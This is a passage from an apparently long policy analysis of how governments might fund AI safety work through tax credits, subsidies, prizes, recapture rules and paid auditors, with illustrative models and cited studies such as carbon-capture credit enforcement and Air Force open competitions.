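The products are not necessarily too safe. In this case, the deployers' target is only 3% above the level that would be best for companies and customers together, and that calculation leaves out the direct harm accidents do to customers. An appendix to Tsoy's paper includes this harm. If more data can prevent it, the deployers' target is too low once the harm to customers exceeds about 8% of the deployers' own losses from accidents.

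More competition can also reduce safety. With the same values, going from two deployers to ten lowers each one's target by about a third, because each has fewer sales and so saves less money by preventing accidents.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, find a similar division in a model of product quality. Two competing deployers train a provider's AI model on their own data. Stronger price competition leads them to use less data, while stronger quality competition leads them to use more. Quality competition would improve safety only if customers could tell which product was safer.

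Qian and colleagues also find that compute subsidies benefit consumers only when computing power and data preparation are fairly cheap. Preparing data can be expensive. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions for its AI legal assistant. Cheaper chips would not have reduced that work. Beijing's city government already spends 100 million yuan a year on compute subsidies for companies that offer services based on large models.

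### How a weak standard can make a product less safe

A safety rule for deployers can reduce the provider's investment so much that the final product becomes less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this in a model with one provider and one specialist, a firm that adapts the provider's AI to a field such as law or medicine. The two firms share the revenue in fixed proportions.

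An earlier version of the paper includes a simple example. In dollar terms, suppose each point of safety brings in $1 million of revenue, which the provider and the specialist split equally. Adding *x* points costs either company $10,000 × *x*², so each additional point costs more than the last. Without a rule, each company adds 25 points, for a total of 50. If the government then requires the specialist to reach 49 points, the provider can stop its safety work altogether and leave the product at 49, because the specialist will still earn a small profit by adding all 49 points itself.

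| Policy | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| Specialist must reach 49 | 0 | 49 | 49 | $24.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Specialist gets $3 million for reaching 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 million | $7 million |
| Provider must reach 50 and specialist 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

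The loss of one point is small, but weaker rules can reduce safety further. In this example, any required level between 37.5 and 50 lowers safety to that level. A requirement of 38 points would therefore reduce safety by almost a quarter.

Laufer and colleagues study rules rather than rewards, but a reward can have the same effect in their model. The third row of the table shows a targeted incentive that pays the specialist $3 million for reaching 40 points, a level it would exceed without the reward. The provider can stop its own safety work once it knows that the specialist will work for the reward. The government then pays the reward and gets a less safe product. Rewards for deployers that meet a low standard could therefore be worse than no rewards.

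The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule for the specialist backfires whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. The later version extends the result to companies that invest in performance as well as safety, provided they would invest in both without a rule. A rule that applies only to the provider does not backfire.

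Suitable rules for both companies can make both better off: in the last row of the table, each earns a third more than without a rule. They could not reach this outcome by promising each other that they would do more, because the specialist would gain by breaking its promise after the provider had done its share.

### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a rule that requires less than the deployers' own target changes nothing, and a stricter one never reduces safety. One reason the other model gives a different result is how deployers respond when a provider does less. Tsoy's deployers pay a constant price for data, and each extra unit prevents fewer accidents, so they make up for everything the provider leaves out. In the other model, revenue rises steadily with safety, but each point the specialist adds costs more than the last, so the specialist adds the same 25 points whatever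 the provider has done. Without a rule, a provider in that model that does less ends up with a less safe product and loses revenue, but a weak rule protects it from most of that loss.

The other reason is when the companies negotiate the provider's pay. In the backfiring model, they agree on their shares before either invests, so the provider's share stays the same if it leaves the specialist with more work. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate after the provider has invested. A deployer with more safety work left to do can afford only a smaller fee, so the provider loses money by doing less.

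This difference in timing is enough to prevent backfiring in the $1 million example. Suppose the two companies instead agreed on a flat fee after the provider had finished, with the specialist paying half of the revenue left after its own safety costs. The specialist would keep all the revenue from any further improvement, so it would add 50 points. The provider would add 25, and no required level below the resulting total of 75 would give it a reason to do less. Laufer and colleagues also let companies negotiate their shares and found that weak rules still backfired, but those negotiations took place before anyone invested.

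The rule about subsidising the last investor also depends on these assumptions. In the backfiring model's example, a 25% subsidy to either company raises safety from 50 to 58 points, because neither company does less when the other does more. Real deployers may replace part, but not all, of what a provider leaves out. A subsidy to the provider would then improve safety, but by less than the extra work it paid for.

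### Finding the last investor

For the main results, Tsoy assumes that all deployers are identical. If they differ, the last investor can vary from one product to another. Suppose the provider contributes 90 to safety, a bank's target is 140 and a travel agency's is 70. The bank adds the remaining 50, and the agency adds nothing. If a subsidy raised the provider's contribution to 100, the agency's chatbot would become safer and the bank's would stay the same.

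A 25% subsidy to both deployers would raise the bank's target to 162 and the agency's to 81, which is still below the provider's contribution of 90. But the provider's work would save the bank less money, so the provider might cut its contribution to 85, making the agency's chatbot less safe.

The last investor can also differ between kinds of safety. A provider might prevent abusive language more thoroughly than any travel agency would, while each agency still had to correct what the model said about that agency's cancellation terms. A government could then subsidise the provider for the first kind of work and deployers for the second. This would be more narrowly targeted than any of the tax credit proposals described earlier, and officials would need to know who was still investing in each kind of safety.

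Higher fines for accidents would avoid that problem because they raise total safety no matter which firm invests last. In Tsoy's model, increasing the deployers' cost of accidents by a third raises their target by as much as a 25% subsidy does, at no cost to the government. But fines reduce profits, so some firms might stop using the provider's model. The comparison also assumes perfect enforcement of safety rules, an assumption questioned in the next section.

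Both models also assume that deployers can only add to the provider's safety work. But Laufer and colleagues note that further training can weaken an AI model's safeguards, especially when anyone can download the model. Some of the safety that a government paid the provider for could then be lost before the product reaches customers.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, such as abusive language or unqualified advice. A travel agency has a reason to correct its chatbot's legal advice, because customers will complain. But it lacks the expertise and the commercial incentive to find out whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Even with generous subsidies, a government could not rely on deployers to reduce that kind of risk when the provider had not done enough.

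## Certification, audits and repayment

Fines and rewards both depend on someone finding out whether a company has told the truth. A company normally claims a US tax credit on its own return, before any official has looked at the work. The IRS may or may not audit the return later. If a safety credit worked this way, the government would pay companies before checking their claims.

### From the research team to the tax return

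A developer that wanted to claim a credit for studying whether its models can hide their reasoning would have to record who worked on the project, for how long, and how much computing power they used. The existing research credit requires some of these records. Bloomberg Government's *Can Soaring Tech Salaries Still Qualify for R&D Tax Credits?* says that eligibility depends on the nature of the work, so even a salary of several million dollars can qualify. From the 2026 tax year, most claimants must also break down their spending by "business component", meaning the product or process they want to improve, according to Strike Tax's *Form 6765 Section G Becomes Mandatory in 2026*. *Research Credit Audits* (Roberson, Donatello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IRS now scrutinizes these claims more closely.

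Such records would not show what the research was for. The best evidence of its purpose would be a plan, written before the project began, in which the team named the danger it would study and the result it hoped for. An estimate managers made at year-end, once they knew about the credit, would be much weaker evidence.

Under ARI's proposal, the IRS would enforce the conditions, and the agencies it consulted could advise on definitions and on standards for published findings. Haykel gives those agencies no role in judging individual claims, so an IRS examiner would have to decide, for example, whether a study of a chatbot's politeness was alignment research. The examiner would also have to check that the developer's public safety framework contained eight elements, including "ethical development commitments" and statements of what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold.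 Checking whether the developer keeps these commitments would be much harder than checking that the framework includes them.

Outsiders could judge the published findings, but usually only after the government had paid. ARI proposes no special repayment rule for a developer whose findings prove trivial or that abandons its framework a year later. The IRS could still use its ordinary powers to recover a credit that did not meet the rules when the developer claimed it.

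Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put more weight on documents and penalties. Arbel says their scheme relies on attestations as well as audits. An attestation is a formal statement whose signer is answerable if it is false. According to an automatically generated summary of *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), the draft of their article, developers would also have to keep detailed safety documentation. The IRS would draw on emerging industry benchmarks and its experience with research credits. That experience would help it decide whether work was research, but many benchmarks reward general ability.

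A government could instead have a technical agency certify each project before it started, leaving the tax authority to check only the money. If a dozen developers each submitted 50 projects a year and each review took 40 hours, the agency would need about 13 full-time specialists. That is a small expense for a scheme that might pay out $120 million a year. It would be harder to hire people who understood the research and whom developers trusted with their secrets.

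### Taking the money back after an accident

Recapture, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel use the term, could take back even a credit that a developer had claimed honestly. Narotzki reports that their draft would apply it if "significant safety failures" occurred after the developer had received the benefit. The developer could also owe a tax surcharge for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that foreseeably harmed critical infrastructure. The money would pay for independent safety research and better benchmarks.

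This gives a developer some reason to care about results as well as paperwork. Suppose it has received $10 million in credits, and more testing would cut its chance of a serious accident from 10% to 6%. The testing would save it $400,000 in expected repayments, whichever budget the money for it came from.

However, the repayment depends on the size of the credit, not the size of the harm. A developer that had claimed $10 million and caused $1 billion of damage would repay $10 million, while one that caused the same damage but had never claimed the credit would repay nothing. A company that expected trouble could decline the credit, so only the surcharge would affect it. Recapture also gives developers a reason to hide accidents or dispute how significant they were. An honest developer might also do excellent research on deception and then lose the credit because of an unrelated failure in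 its coding product.

A flaw in a model might also appear too late for the IRS to act, because the agency normally has only three years after a company files a return to demand more tax. A recapture law would need its own time limit, but a longer limit would leave honest developers unsure for longer whether they could keep the money.

Eyal-Cohen, writing as Mirit Eyal, has since applied the idea to innovation incentives in general. Harpaz (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, describes Eyal's model law, which would tie these incentives to companies' environmental, social and governance performance and include a "measured and predictable" recapture mechanism. Predictability would help companies plan. But ratings of that performance cover matters as different as carbon emissions and board membership, so they would be a poor guide to whether a particular AI model was dangerous.

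### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a developer makes a false claim worth *C*. If nobody finds out, it keeps *C*. If the government finds out, the developer repays *C* and also pays a penalty of *f* × *C*. With a probability *p* of detection, its expected gain is

(1 − *p*) × *C* − *p* × *f* × *C*.

This falls to zero or below when

*p* ≥ 1/(1 + *f*).

Repayment alone doesn't deter a company that cares only about money unless detection is certain, because a company that is caught only ends up where it started. If the company must also pay a penalty of 20% of the repayment, the chance of detection has to be at least 83% to deter it.

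A caught developer may also lose future credits or customers. If these losses equal a fraction *h* of the claim, the condition becomes *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *f* + *h*). The table applies this condition to the developer described earlier, which collected $12.5 million by reclassifying $50 million of ordinary training and also had a genuine claim to $10 million a year.

| What the developer loses if caught, besides the false credit | Loss as a multiple of the false credit | Chance of detection needed |
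|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% |
| 20% penalty | 0.2 | 83% |
| 75% penalty | 0.75 | 57% |
| 200% penalty | 2 | 33% |
| 20% penalty and a three-year ban from the credit | 2.19 | 31% |
| 20% penalty and $50 million of lost business | 4.2 | 19% |

The three-year ban works well because it costs the developer about $25 million in genuine credits, discounted at 10%. But it also removes the government's incentive for the developer to do real safety research during those years.

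The last row shows what Arbel's argument about reputation requires. If the chance of detection were only 10%, this developer would need to expect about $110 million of damage to its business for a 20% penalty to deter it. It would expect hardly any damage if the IRS settled the matter confidentially. A fixed loss also deters large false claims less well than small ones. If the developer reclassified all $200 million of its mixed-purpose training, it would collect $50 million, and the same $50 million of lost business would deter it only if the chance of detection was at least 45%.

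The chance of detection is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the auditor recognises the false claim. With only a dozen developers, a tax authority could audit them all every year, but if its examiners recognised relabelled work only half the time, the government would still need a penalty of 100%.

Larger penalties also deter developers whose claims are honest but uncertain to be accepted. Suppose a project costs $4 million and is worth $3.5 million to the developer, who will therefore go ahead only if the expected government support is at least $500,000. A 25% credit would pay $1 million, but the developer is certain to be audited and expects a 60% chance that the examiner will accept the project. The credit is worth $600,000 on average without a penalty, and $520,000 with a penalty of 20% of the rejected credit. A 75% penalty would reduce that to $300,000, and the developer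 would drop the project. This risk is greatest for unusual projects that an examiner has not seen before.

US law partly avoids the problem by basing the penalty on intent. The usual penalty for a careless understatement of tax is 20%, and the 75% penalty applies only to fraud, which the IRS has to prove. This protects honest developers, but it also protects most developers that relabel their work, because they can claim to have read a vague word such as "alignment" generously. For them the relevant figure is probably 83%, or 100% if they can persuade the IRS to waive the penalty.

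If officials ruled in advance on whether a developer's project qualified, the government could use heavier penalties with less harm. The developer would describe the project to them, and would then risk a large penalty only if it had misdescribed the project or carried out a different one.

### Carbon credits without monitoring plans

The US tax credit for carbon capture, section 45Q of the tax code, shows what can happen when one agency pays and another holds the evidence. A company earns a fixed sum for each ton of carbon dioxide it captures and stores underground. To claim for storage, companies needed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to approve their plan for detecting leaks. The IRS handled the claims.

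In April 2020, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2020), reported that ten of the 672 taxpayers that claimed the credit for tax years 2010 to 2019 accounted for 99.9% of the money, which came to just over $1 billion. These ten had claimed $893.9 million, or 87% of the total, without an approved plan at the time.

The IRS could easily have checked which claimants lacked approved plans, since the EPA published every approved plan on its website. But the IRS did not instruct examiners, in its manual or in the instructions for the tax form, to coordinate with the EPA, and it had no duty to tell the EPA who was claiming the credit. The IRS could have avoided most of the problem by refusing to process any claim that didn't include the number of an approved plan. A safety credit could use the same check if a technical agency certified projects in advance.

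TIGTA counted 25 filings by these companies that lacked a plan, one for each company and tax year. The IRS had examined 17 and refused the whole credit in 14, recovering or withholding about $531 million, or 59% of the improper claims by value. If we treat that share as the chance of detection, a penalty would have to be about 68% of the refused credit to make such claims unprofitable. With a 20% penalty, the companies would have paid $106 million and kept $363 million of improper credits.

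Later audits may have recovered more, since three companies still had open audits in February 2020. TIGTA established only that the companies lacked the required plans. They may still have stored the carbon they claimed credits for, and some may have believed another form of proof was acceptable.

Industry representatives quoted in the *Washington Examiner*'s *Treasury watchdog finds hundreds of millions in improperly claimed carbon capture tax credits* argued that the IRS's refusals showed enforcement was working. One said that a few companies trying to take advantage of the incentive did not mean anything was wrong with it. But ten companies receive nearly all the money, so a few could improperly take most of it. A credit for frontier AI developers would be just as concentrated. It would also be harder to examine, because examiners would have to judge the purpose of research instead of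 checking whether a plan existed.

TIGTA said that the IRS would need a special campaign to examine every claimant. In February 2024, the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense (2024) was still asking the IRS whether it had started one and what penalties it had imposed. A 2021 rule set separate standards of proof for ordinary underground storage and for injecting carbon dioxide to push out more oil (Taxpayers for Common Sense, *IRS Implementation of the Carbon Oxide Sequestration Credit 45Q*, 2024).

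In September 2025, the EPA proposed to end the reporting programme on which the credit relied. The Treasury responded with a temporary alternative for 2025. If the EPA did not open its reporting system by June 10, 2026, a company could have an independent engineer or geologist certify its annual report under penalty of perjury. According to Baker Botts' *Treasury Establishes 45Q Carbon Capture Tax Credit Safe Harbor*, the Treasury did not define "independent", and the company would keep the certificate in its own files instead of filing it with its tax return. A safety credit that relied on another agency's tests could likewise lose its evidence while the payments continued.

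### How to pay the verifier

A government that lacks expertise can license private companies to check developers, but these verifiers need a reason to be thorough. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to pay them. A bounty pays a verifier for each unsafe developer it catches. Under "vigilant incentives", the government always pays the verifier but takes the money back if it discovers that the verifier missed an unsafe developer.

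In the model, a verifier can spend money on good tools and staff or do almost nothing. Developers see this choice before they decide whether to work safely. Both groups tend to copy whatever earns others the most. The table shows a verifier's profit in one of the main examples. In this example, careful checking costs 1 and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, careless checking costs nothing and catches nobody, and the government pays 1.2.

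| How developers behave | Bounty, careful verifier | Bounty, careless verifier | Vigilant, careful verifier | Vigilant, careless verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the verifier is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes developers that respond to scrutiny. Under a bounty, a careful verifier makes these developers behave safely, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses its investment. Verifiers therefore learn to be careless and developers remain unsafe, even if the bounty is larger. Bova and colleagues compare this with credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis, which let new risks go largely unnoticed.

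Vigilant incentives reward the verifier for deterring unsafe work, even when it finds none. A careful verifier earns 0.2 and a careless one loses its payment. If careless verifiers catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of checking carefully. If they sometimes catch unsafe developers by luck, it has to be larger. In the model the condition is

*g* > *k*/(1 − *q*²),

where *g* is the payment, *k* is the extra cost of careful checking and *q* is a careless verifier's chance of catching an unsafe developer. If *q* is 0.5, the payment has to be at least a third larger than the extra cost.

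Vigilant incentives can still fail to keep verifiers careful. If all developers are always safe, a careless verifier earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so verifiers can become complacent and developers can later take advantage. If developers are unsafe whatever the verifier does, careful checking also loses money at this level of payment. A payment above about 2.8 would make it profitable, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments lead to more scrutiny of low-risk work, which slows development for little benefit.

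The government also has to discover what the verifier missed, and the model assumes that it always does. If it discovered only a quarter of the misses, the payment would have to be more than four times the cost of careful checking. That might be affordable for a test of known attacks, where officials could repeat a sample of the tests themselves, but a miss in a test for deception might stay hidden for years.

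Verifiers in the model also never wrongly accuse a safe developer. A real verifier that lost its fee for approving a false claim, but lost nothing for rejecting a genuine one, would reject every doubtful project. To prevent this, the government could let developers appeal, and could also withdraw the verifier's fee for rejections that turned out to be wrong.

### When the developer chooses its auditor

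*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that companies themselves or contracted evaluators currently do most of the verification of frontier AI systems. An evaluator that depends on a developer for future contracts has a reason to be lenient.

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the client for ten years. At a 10% discount rate, that profit is worth about $6.1 million today. The auditor suspects that the developer's safety claim is false, and it will lose the client if it says so. If it stays silent, it faces a 20% chance of being exposed and losing $20 million in other business, which is an expected loss of $4 million. Staying silent therefore pays better, even if the developer has never asked for a favourable report.

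A rule against paying more for a favourable report would not change this calculation, because the auditor could still lose future work over an unfavourable one. The government could instead assign auditors, pay them from a levy on all developers and have a second auditor repeat some of the work. Assigning auditors would be difficult at first, because few organisations have the necessary expertise and many of their staff may have worked for a developer or hope to.

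### The audits that Illinois will require

Illinois will create steady demand for AI auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

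The auditor will examine whether the developer complies with the rules on safety frameworks and assess its internal controls, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The rules, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, require a framework to cover matters such as the use of outside assessors and the review of safeguards before a decision to deploy a model. An auditor can check such matters from internal records and interviews.

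Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the audit's result, and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor could still worry about losing next year's contract.

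The IRS could accept a clean Illinois audit as evidence that a developer follows the safety framework that ARI's credit requires. But the audit would do little to prevent relabelling, because the auditor will not work out how much of a training run was safety research. The audit also would not show whether a developer had earned a subsidy that depended on reaching a common level of safety, because the auditor largely checks each developer against its own promises. If the government paid developers for clean audits, they would have a reason to promise less.

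The reports will also leave out some of the evidence. A developer can redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It sends the redacted version to the state attorney general and the emergency management agency, and publishes it with a summary. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, although the developer must keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. A reward scheme could close this gap by paying only developers that agree to show officials the full version.

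The scheme would need its own penalties, because the law's fines would be too small to protect a large credit on their own. Those fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine on a false claim worth $12.5 million is an 8% penalty, which would deter the developer only if the chance of detection were at least 93%.

Other governments are considering who should be allowed to audit. California has considered a public register of AI auditors, which could help a tax authority find them and record complaints against them. Registration alone would not show that an auditor could recognise safety research. According to DLA Piper, a federal discussion draft called the Great American AI Act goes further by having the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. With licensing,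 the government could punish an auditor that approved a false claim by revoking its licence, even if the developer had chosen and paid the auditor.

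## Choosing how narrowly to target

When a government narrows a reward, it spends less on work that developers would have done anyway. But if it also raises the rate, developers gain more from each dollar they relabel as listed work and each researcher they move to it. The example of a hypothetical industry shows how these effects can change which design is better value.

### Two designs for one industry

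Suppose a country's AI developers spend $320 million a year on real safety work and $700 million on mixed-purpose work, such as training that makes a model both more useful and better behaved. For each 1% cut in the price of real safety work, they do 1% more of it. The amount of mixed-purpose work stays the same, because they do it for commercial reasons. These figures are illustrative.

The government considers a broad 10% credit on both kinds of work, and a targeted 40% credit on work from a list that covers half of the real safety work. The third and fourth rows of the table add gaming to the targeted design. In the third, developers staff half of the added work with people moved from unlisted safety projects. In the fourth, they also relabel $100 million of mixed-purpose work as listed work.

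| Design | Safety work added | Unlisted safety work lost | Cost to government | Cost per net added dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad 10% credit | 10% × $320m = $32m | 0 | 10% × ($320m + $32m + $700m) = $105.2m | $3.29 |
| Targeted 40% credit | 40% × $160m = $64m | 0 | 40% × ($160m + $64m) = $89.6m | $1.40 |
| Targeted, with displacement | $64m | $32m | $89.6m | $2.80 |
| Targeted, with displacement and relabelling | $64m | $32m | 40% × ($160m + $64m + $100m) = $129.6m | $4.05 |

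The targeted credit costs less than half as much per added dollar as the broad one without gaming, but more with both kinds of gaming. Either kind alone would have to be severe to make the targeted credit cost more, with developers displacing 57% of the added work or relabelling $302 million. But if they displace half of the added work, relabelling $39 million, or less than 6% of the mixed-purpose work, is enough.

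Developers could game the broad credit too. If they relabelled $100 million of spending from outside both categories, the credit's cost would rise to $3.60 per added dollar. They would have less reason to relabel, since each relabelled dollar would earn them 10 cents instead of 40.

Two-thirds of the broad credit's cost goes to mixed-purpose work. If officials could reliably exclude that work and still cover all real safety work, a 10% credit would cost $35 million, or $1.10 per added dollar. That is less per added dollar than the targeted credit costs even when no one games it, and no safety work would be left unlisted for the credit to displace. The government would save $70 million a year, far more than the cost of employing the dozen or so specialists who might review the projects.

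The table also counts every dollar of safety work as equally valuable. In the multitask model, if each added dollar of listed work displaces fifty cents of unlisted work, and the unlisted work is worth twice as much per dollar, the targeted credit has no net benefit.

The other large assumption is how strongly developers respond to the price. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about 20 years of studies on general research incentives and reports widely varying results. An older survey estimated that a 1% price cut raised research by about 1%, while a study of US states found that a 1% increase in tax credits raised private research by 2.8% to 3.8%. Across 23 OECD countries, each dollar of lost tax revenue led to only 24 cents of additional research in the short run, or $4.17 of lost revenue per added dollar of research. Studies of US firms and small Canadian firms found more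 than a dollar of additional research for each dollar of lost revenue.

The next table repeats the calculation for four levels of response.

| Cost per net added dollar if a 1% price cut raises safety work by | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad 10% credit | $6.48 | $3.29 | $1.69 | $1.16 |
| Targeted 40% credit | $2.40 | $1.40 | $0.90 | $0.73 |
| Targeted, with displacement | $4.80 | $2.80 | $1.80 | $1.47 |
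| Targeted, with displacement and relabelling | $7.30 | $4.05 | $2.43 | $1.88 |

The broad credit benefits most when developers respond more strongly to a price cut, because the government pays the same amount for mixed-purpose work but gets more new safety work. If a 1% price cut raises safety work by more than about 1.7%, displacement alone makes the targeted credit more expensive per dollar of safety work gained. When half of the new listed work displaces other safety work, the government has to pay 40% of two dollars of listed work to gain one dollar overall, so the targeted credit costs at least 80 cents per dollar gained.

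### Comparisons from other kinds of research

Nobody appears to have compared broad and targeted rewards for AI safety in practice. The closest thing to an experiment comes from the US Air Force, which runs one of the largest government research programmes for small firms. It traditionally told firms exactly what it wanted, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions where firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

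Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared broad and narrow targeting. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the ranking by score determined who won. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of winning. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

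Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract by 11.4 percentage points, of venture capital investment by 12 points, and of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a tightly specified award had no positive effect on any of these. It only made the firm more likely to win further awards from the same programme. Open competitions attracted younger firms, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because open awards also helped firms that had previously applied for specified ones. Winning a specified award did increase patenting when its topic was less narrow.

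Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid government adviser during the research. However, the study has passed peer review and is in press at the *Journal of Political Economy* as Van Reenen, Howell and colleagues (2025), *Opening up military innovation*.

This is good evidence against long lists of specific safety projects, but weaker evidence for an automatic tax credit, because evaluators still judged every open proposal. Howell and colleagues also think the open awards worked partly because firms could adapt technology they were already developing for private customers. Research on whether a model deceives its supervisors may have no such customers, so a government that wants it might have to ask for it specifically.

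*Welfare Effects of R&D Support Policies* (Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen, 2024) compares subsidies that Finnish officials tailor to each project with a broader reward, a tax credit at one rate for every firm. It uses records of 6,077 firms from 2000 to 2008. Finland had subsidies but no research tax credit in those years, so the paper simulates one with a model of firms' choices. In the model, both policies raised research by 30% to 50% compared with no support. The credit cost the government over 90% more than the subsidies, but it raised welfare by 1%, whereas the subsidies slightly lowered it once the cost of applying was included.

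The best credit rate was 34% in this version and 24% in the 2017 version (Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen, *Welfare effects of R&D support policies*), so details such as the rate depend heavily on the model. Fornaro reports that a 2026 version still favours the credit.

In Finland, only 18% of firms applied for a subsidy in an average year, so a credit could reach many that subsidies missed. This is the credit's main advantage, but it might not apply to AI safety. If an application cost $200,000 and could bring in $5 million, almost all of a dozen frontier developers would apply, so wider reach would add little. Misreporting could also be a bigger problem in AI safety than in Finland, where the agency paid subsidies against receipts and Takalo and colleagues consider the problem minor.

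Evidence on R&D spending in general does not favour either approach. In the peer-reviewed study *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022) pooled 251 estimates for tax credits and 347 for subsidies, and corrected for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish only striking results. They found that neither instrument systematically did better, and that an extra dollar of either led firms to spend about 7.5 cents more of their own money on research.

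If that spending excludes the government's support, as Dimos and colleagues define it, total research rose by slightly more than the government paid. A broad safety credit would probably do worse, because mixed-purpose work can count as a success for a general research credit but not for a safety credit. Dimos and colleagues also found that credits work best when they reward only increases in spending. Such credits give a firm a weak incentive, as the example of Matrix showed, but they cost the government so little that each public dollar can still produce more research.

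Total spending does not show which projects firms choose. Leo Liu, Fariborz Moshirian, Vikram Nanda and Sheng Xu examine project choice in AI in a working paper titled *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity* and, in a later version, *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*. They contrast tax credits, which let firms choose their own projects, with national AI policies that direct money to risky projects officials consider promising. They measured only the effects of the AI policies, so their results do not show that either approach is better.

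The study compared inventors in countries that had adopted such a policy with inventors in countries that had not yet adopted one or never did. After a policy began, the share of novel AI patents, meaning those unlike any others filed that year, rose by 2.8 percentage points. Inventors filed about 9% fewer AI patents than expected from the comparison, and their citation-weighted output was 37.5% lower than expected. Output still grew in absolute terms, and the gap began to close after about three years. By the eighth year, these inventors were producing more of the most cited patents than expected.

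Novel patents were about 30% more likely than others to receive no citations, but also 12% more likely to be among the top tenth. The earlier version emphasises that officials often failed to fund the projects that turned out to matter most. The figures may not be fully reliable, because the two versions describe different methods of identifying AI patents yet report exactly the same total, 1,568,818. One of the descriptions may be out of date.

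### Four situations

The best design also depends on how well the government can measure the kind of safety it wants and on how much developers differ. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each combination.

| | Similar developers | Very different developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety is easy to measure** | An equal payment to every developer that reaches a fixed level | Payments for several levels, from modest to demanding |
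| **Safety is hard to measure** | A low broad credit, limited as far as possible to safety costs | Grants for research that every developer can use |

For example, a government can test resistance to known attacks fairly well. If four similar developers would each have to spend $10 million to reach a certain level of resistance, the government could offer $11 million to each one that reaches it. It would pay at most $44 million for $40 million of work, without needing to know how the developers did it.

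If the same improvement costs four developers $5 million, $10 million, $20 million and $45 million, paying them all equally is wasteful. To attract all four, the government has to offer $45 million each, or $180 million for $80 million of work. An offer of $20 million attracts three of them for $60 million, but leaves out the developer that finds safety hardest. Paying each developer its own cost would be cheaper, but they would all exaggerate their costs. If the government sets several levels of improvement, with higher payments for higher levels, the fourth developer can earn something for a modest improvement, while the others have a reason to go further.

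The government might instead pick the developers that do the best research. A Finnish study, summarised in ETLA's *Increasing R&D subsidies and tax incentives pays off*, found that giving research subsidies to the most productive firms would be most effective, but that selecting firms purely on that basis is impossible in practice. It found that supporting all firms still brought substantial benefits. Selection is riskier in AI because, as the race model showed, a modest subsidy to one developer can make its rivals less careful.

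When nobody can measure whether safety work has succeeded, as with work on deception, paying for test scores would reward the wrong work. If developers spend similar amounts, a broad credit at a low rate can work instead. The low rate limits the profit from relabelling other spending as safety work, and no developer gains much of an advantage because all of them receive similar credits.

A broad credit works less well when developers differ greatly in size. At a 10% rate, a developer that spends $200 million on safety receives $20 million, and one that spends $10 million receives $1 million. A cap of $3 million per developer would reduce the difference, but the credit would then give the larger developer no incentive to spend more than $30 million. A safer option is to fund university research or a shared testing laboratory whose results everyone can use. But outside researchers seldom have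 access to the newest models, so the government may have to pay or require developers to provide it.

### Combining a broad credit with prizes

The same developer does both measurable and unmeasurable safety work, so a government may want more than one reward. In the invented industry, it could cut the broad credit to 5% and use the savings for five prizes of $10 million each. The credit would add $16 million of safety work and cost $52 million. Suppose developers spend $40 million trying to win the prizes and take $10 million of that from other safety work. Together, the credit and prizes would then add a net $46 million of safety work.

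If developers win all five prizes, the government pays $102 million, or $2.21 per added dollar, compared with $3.29 for the 10% credit alone. If they win only two, it pays $1.56 per added dollar. But if they can win by training a model to pass the test without making it safer, the prizes add no safety investment and the cost rises to $6.36 per added dollar. The mixed design is therefore worthwhile only if the prizes are hard to win this way.

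Besides using unseen tests, a government can make faking harder by having another team reproduce the method on a different model. It can also delay part of the prize, for example by paying $4 million when a safeguard passes the test and $6 million two years later if outside attackers still haven't found a reliable way around it. At a 10% discount rate, the delay reduces the prize's value to the developer by about $1 million.

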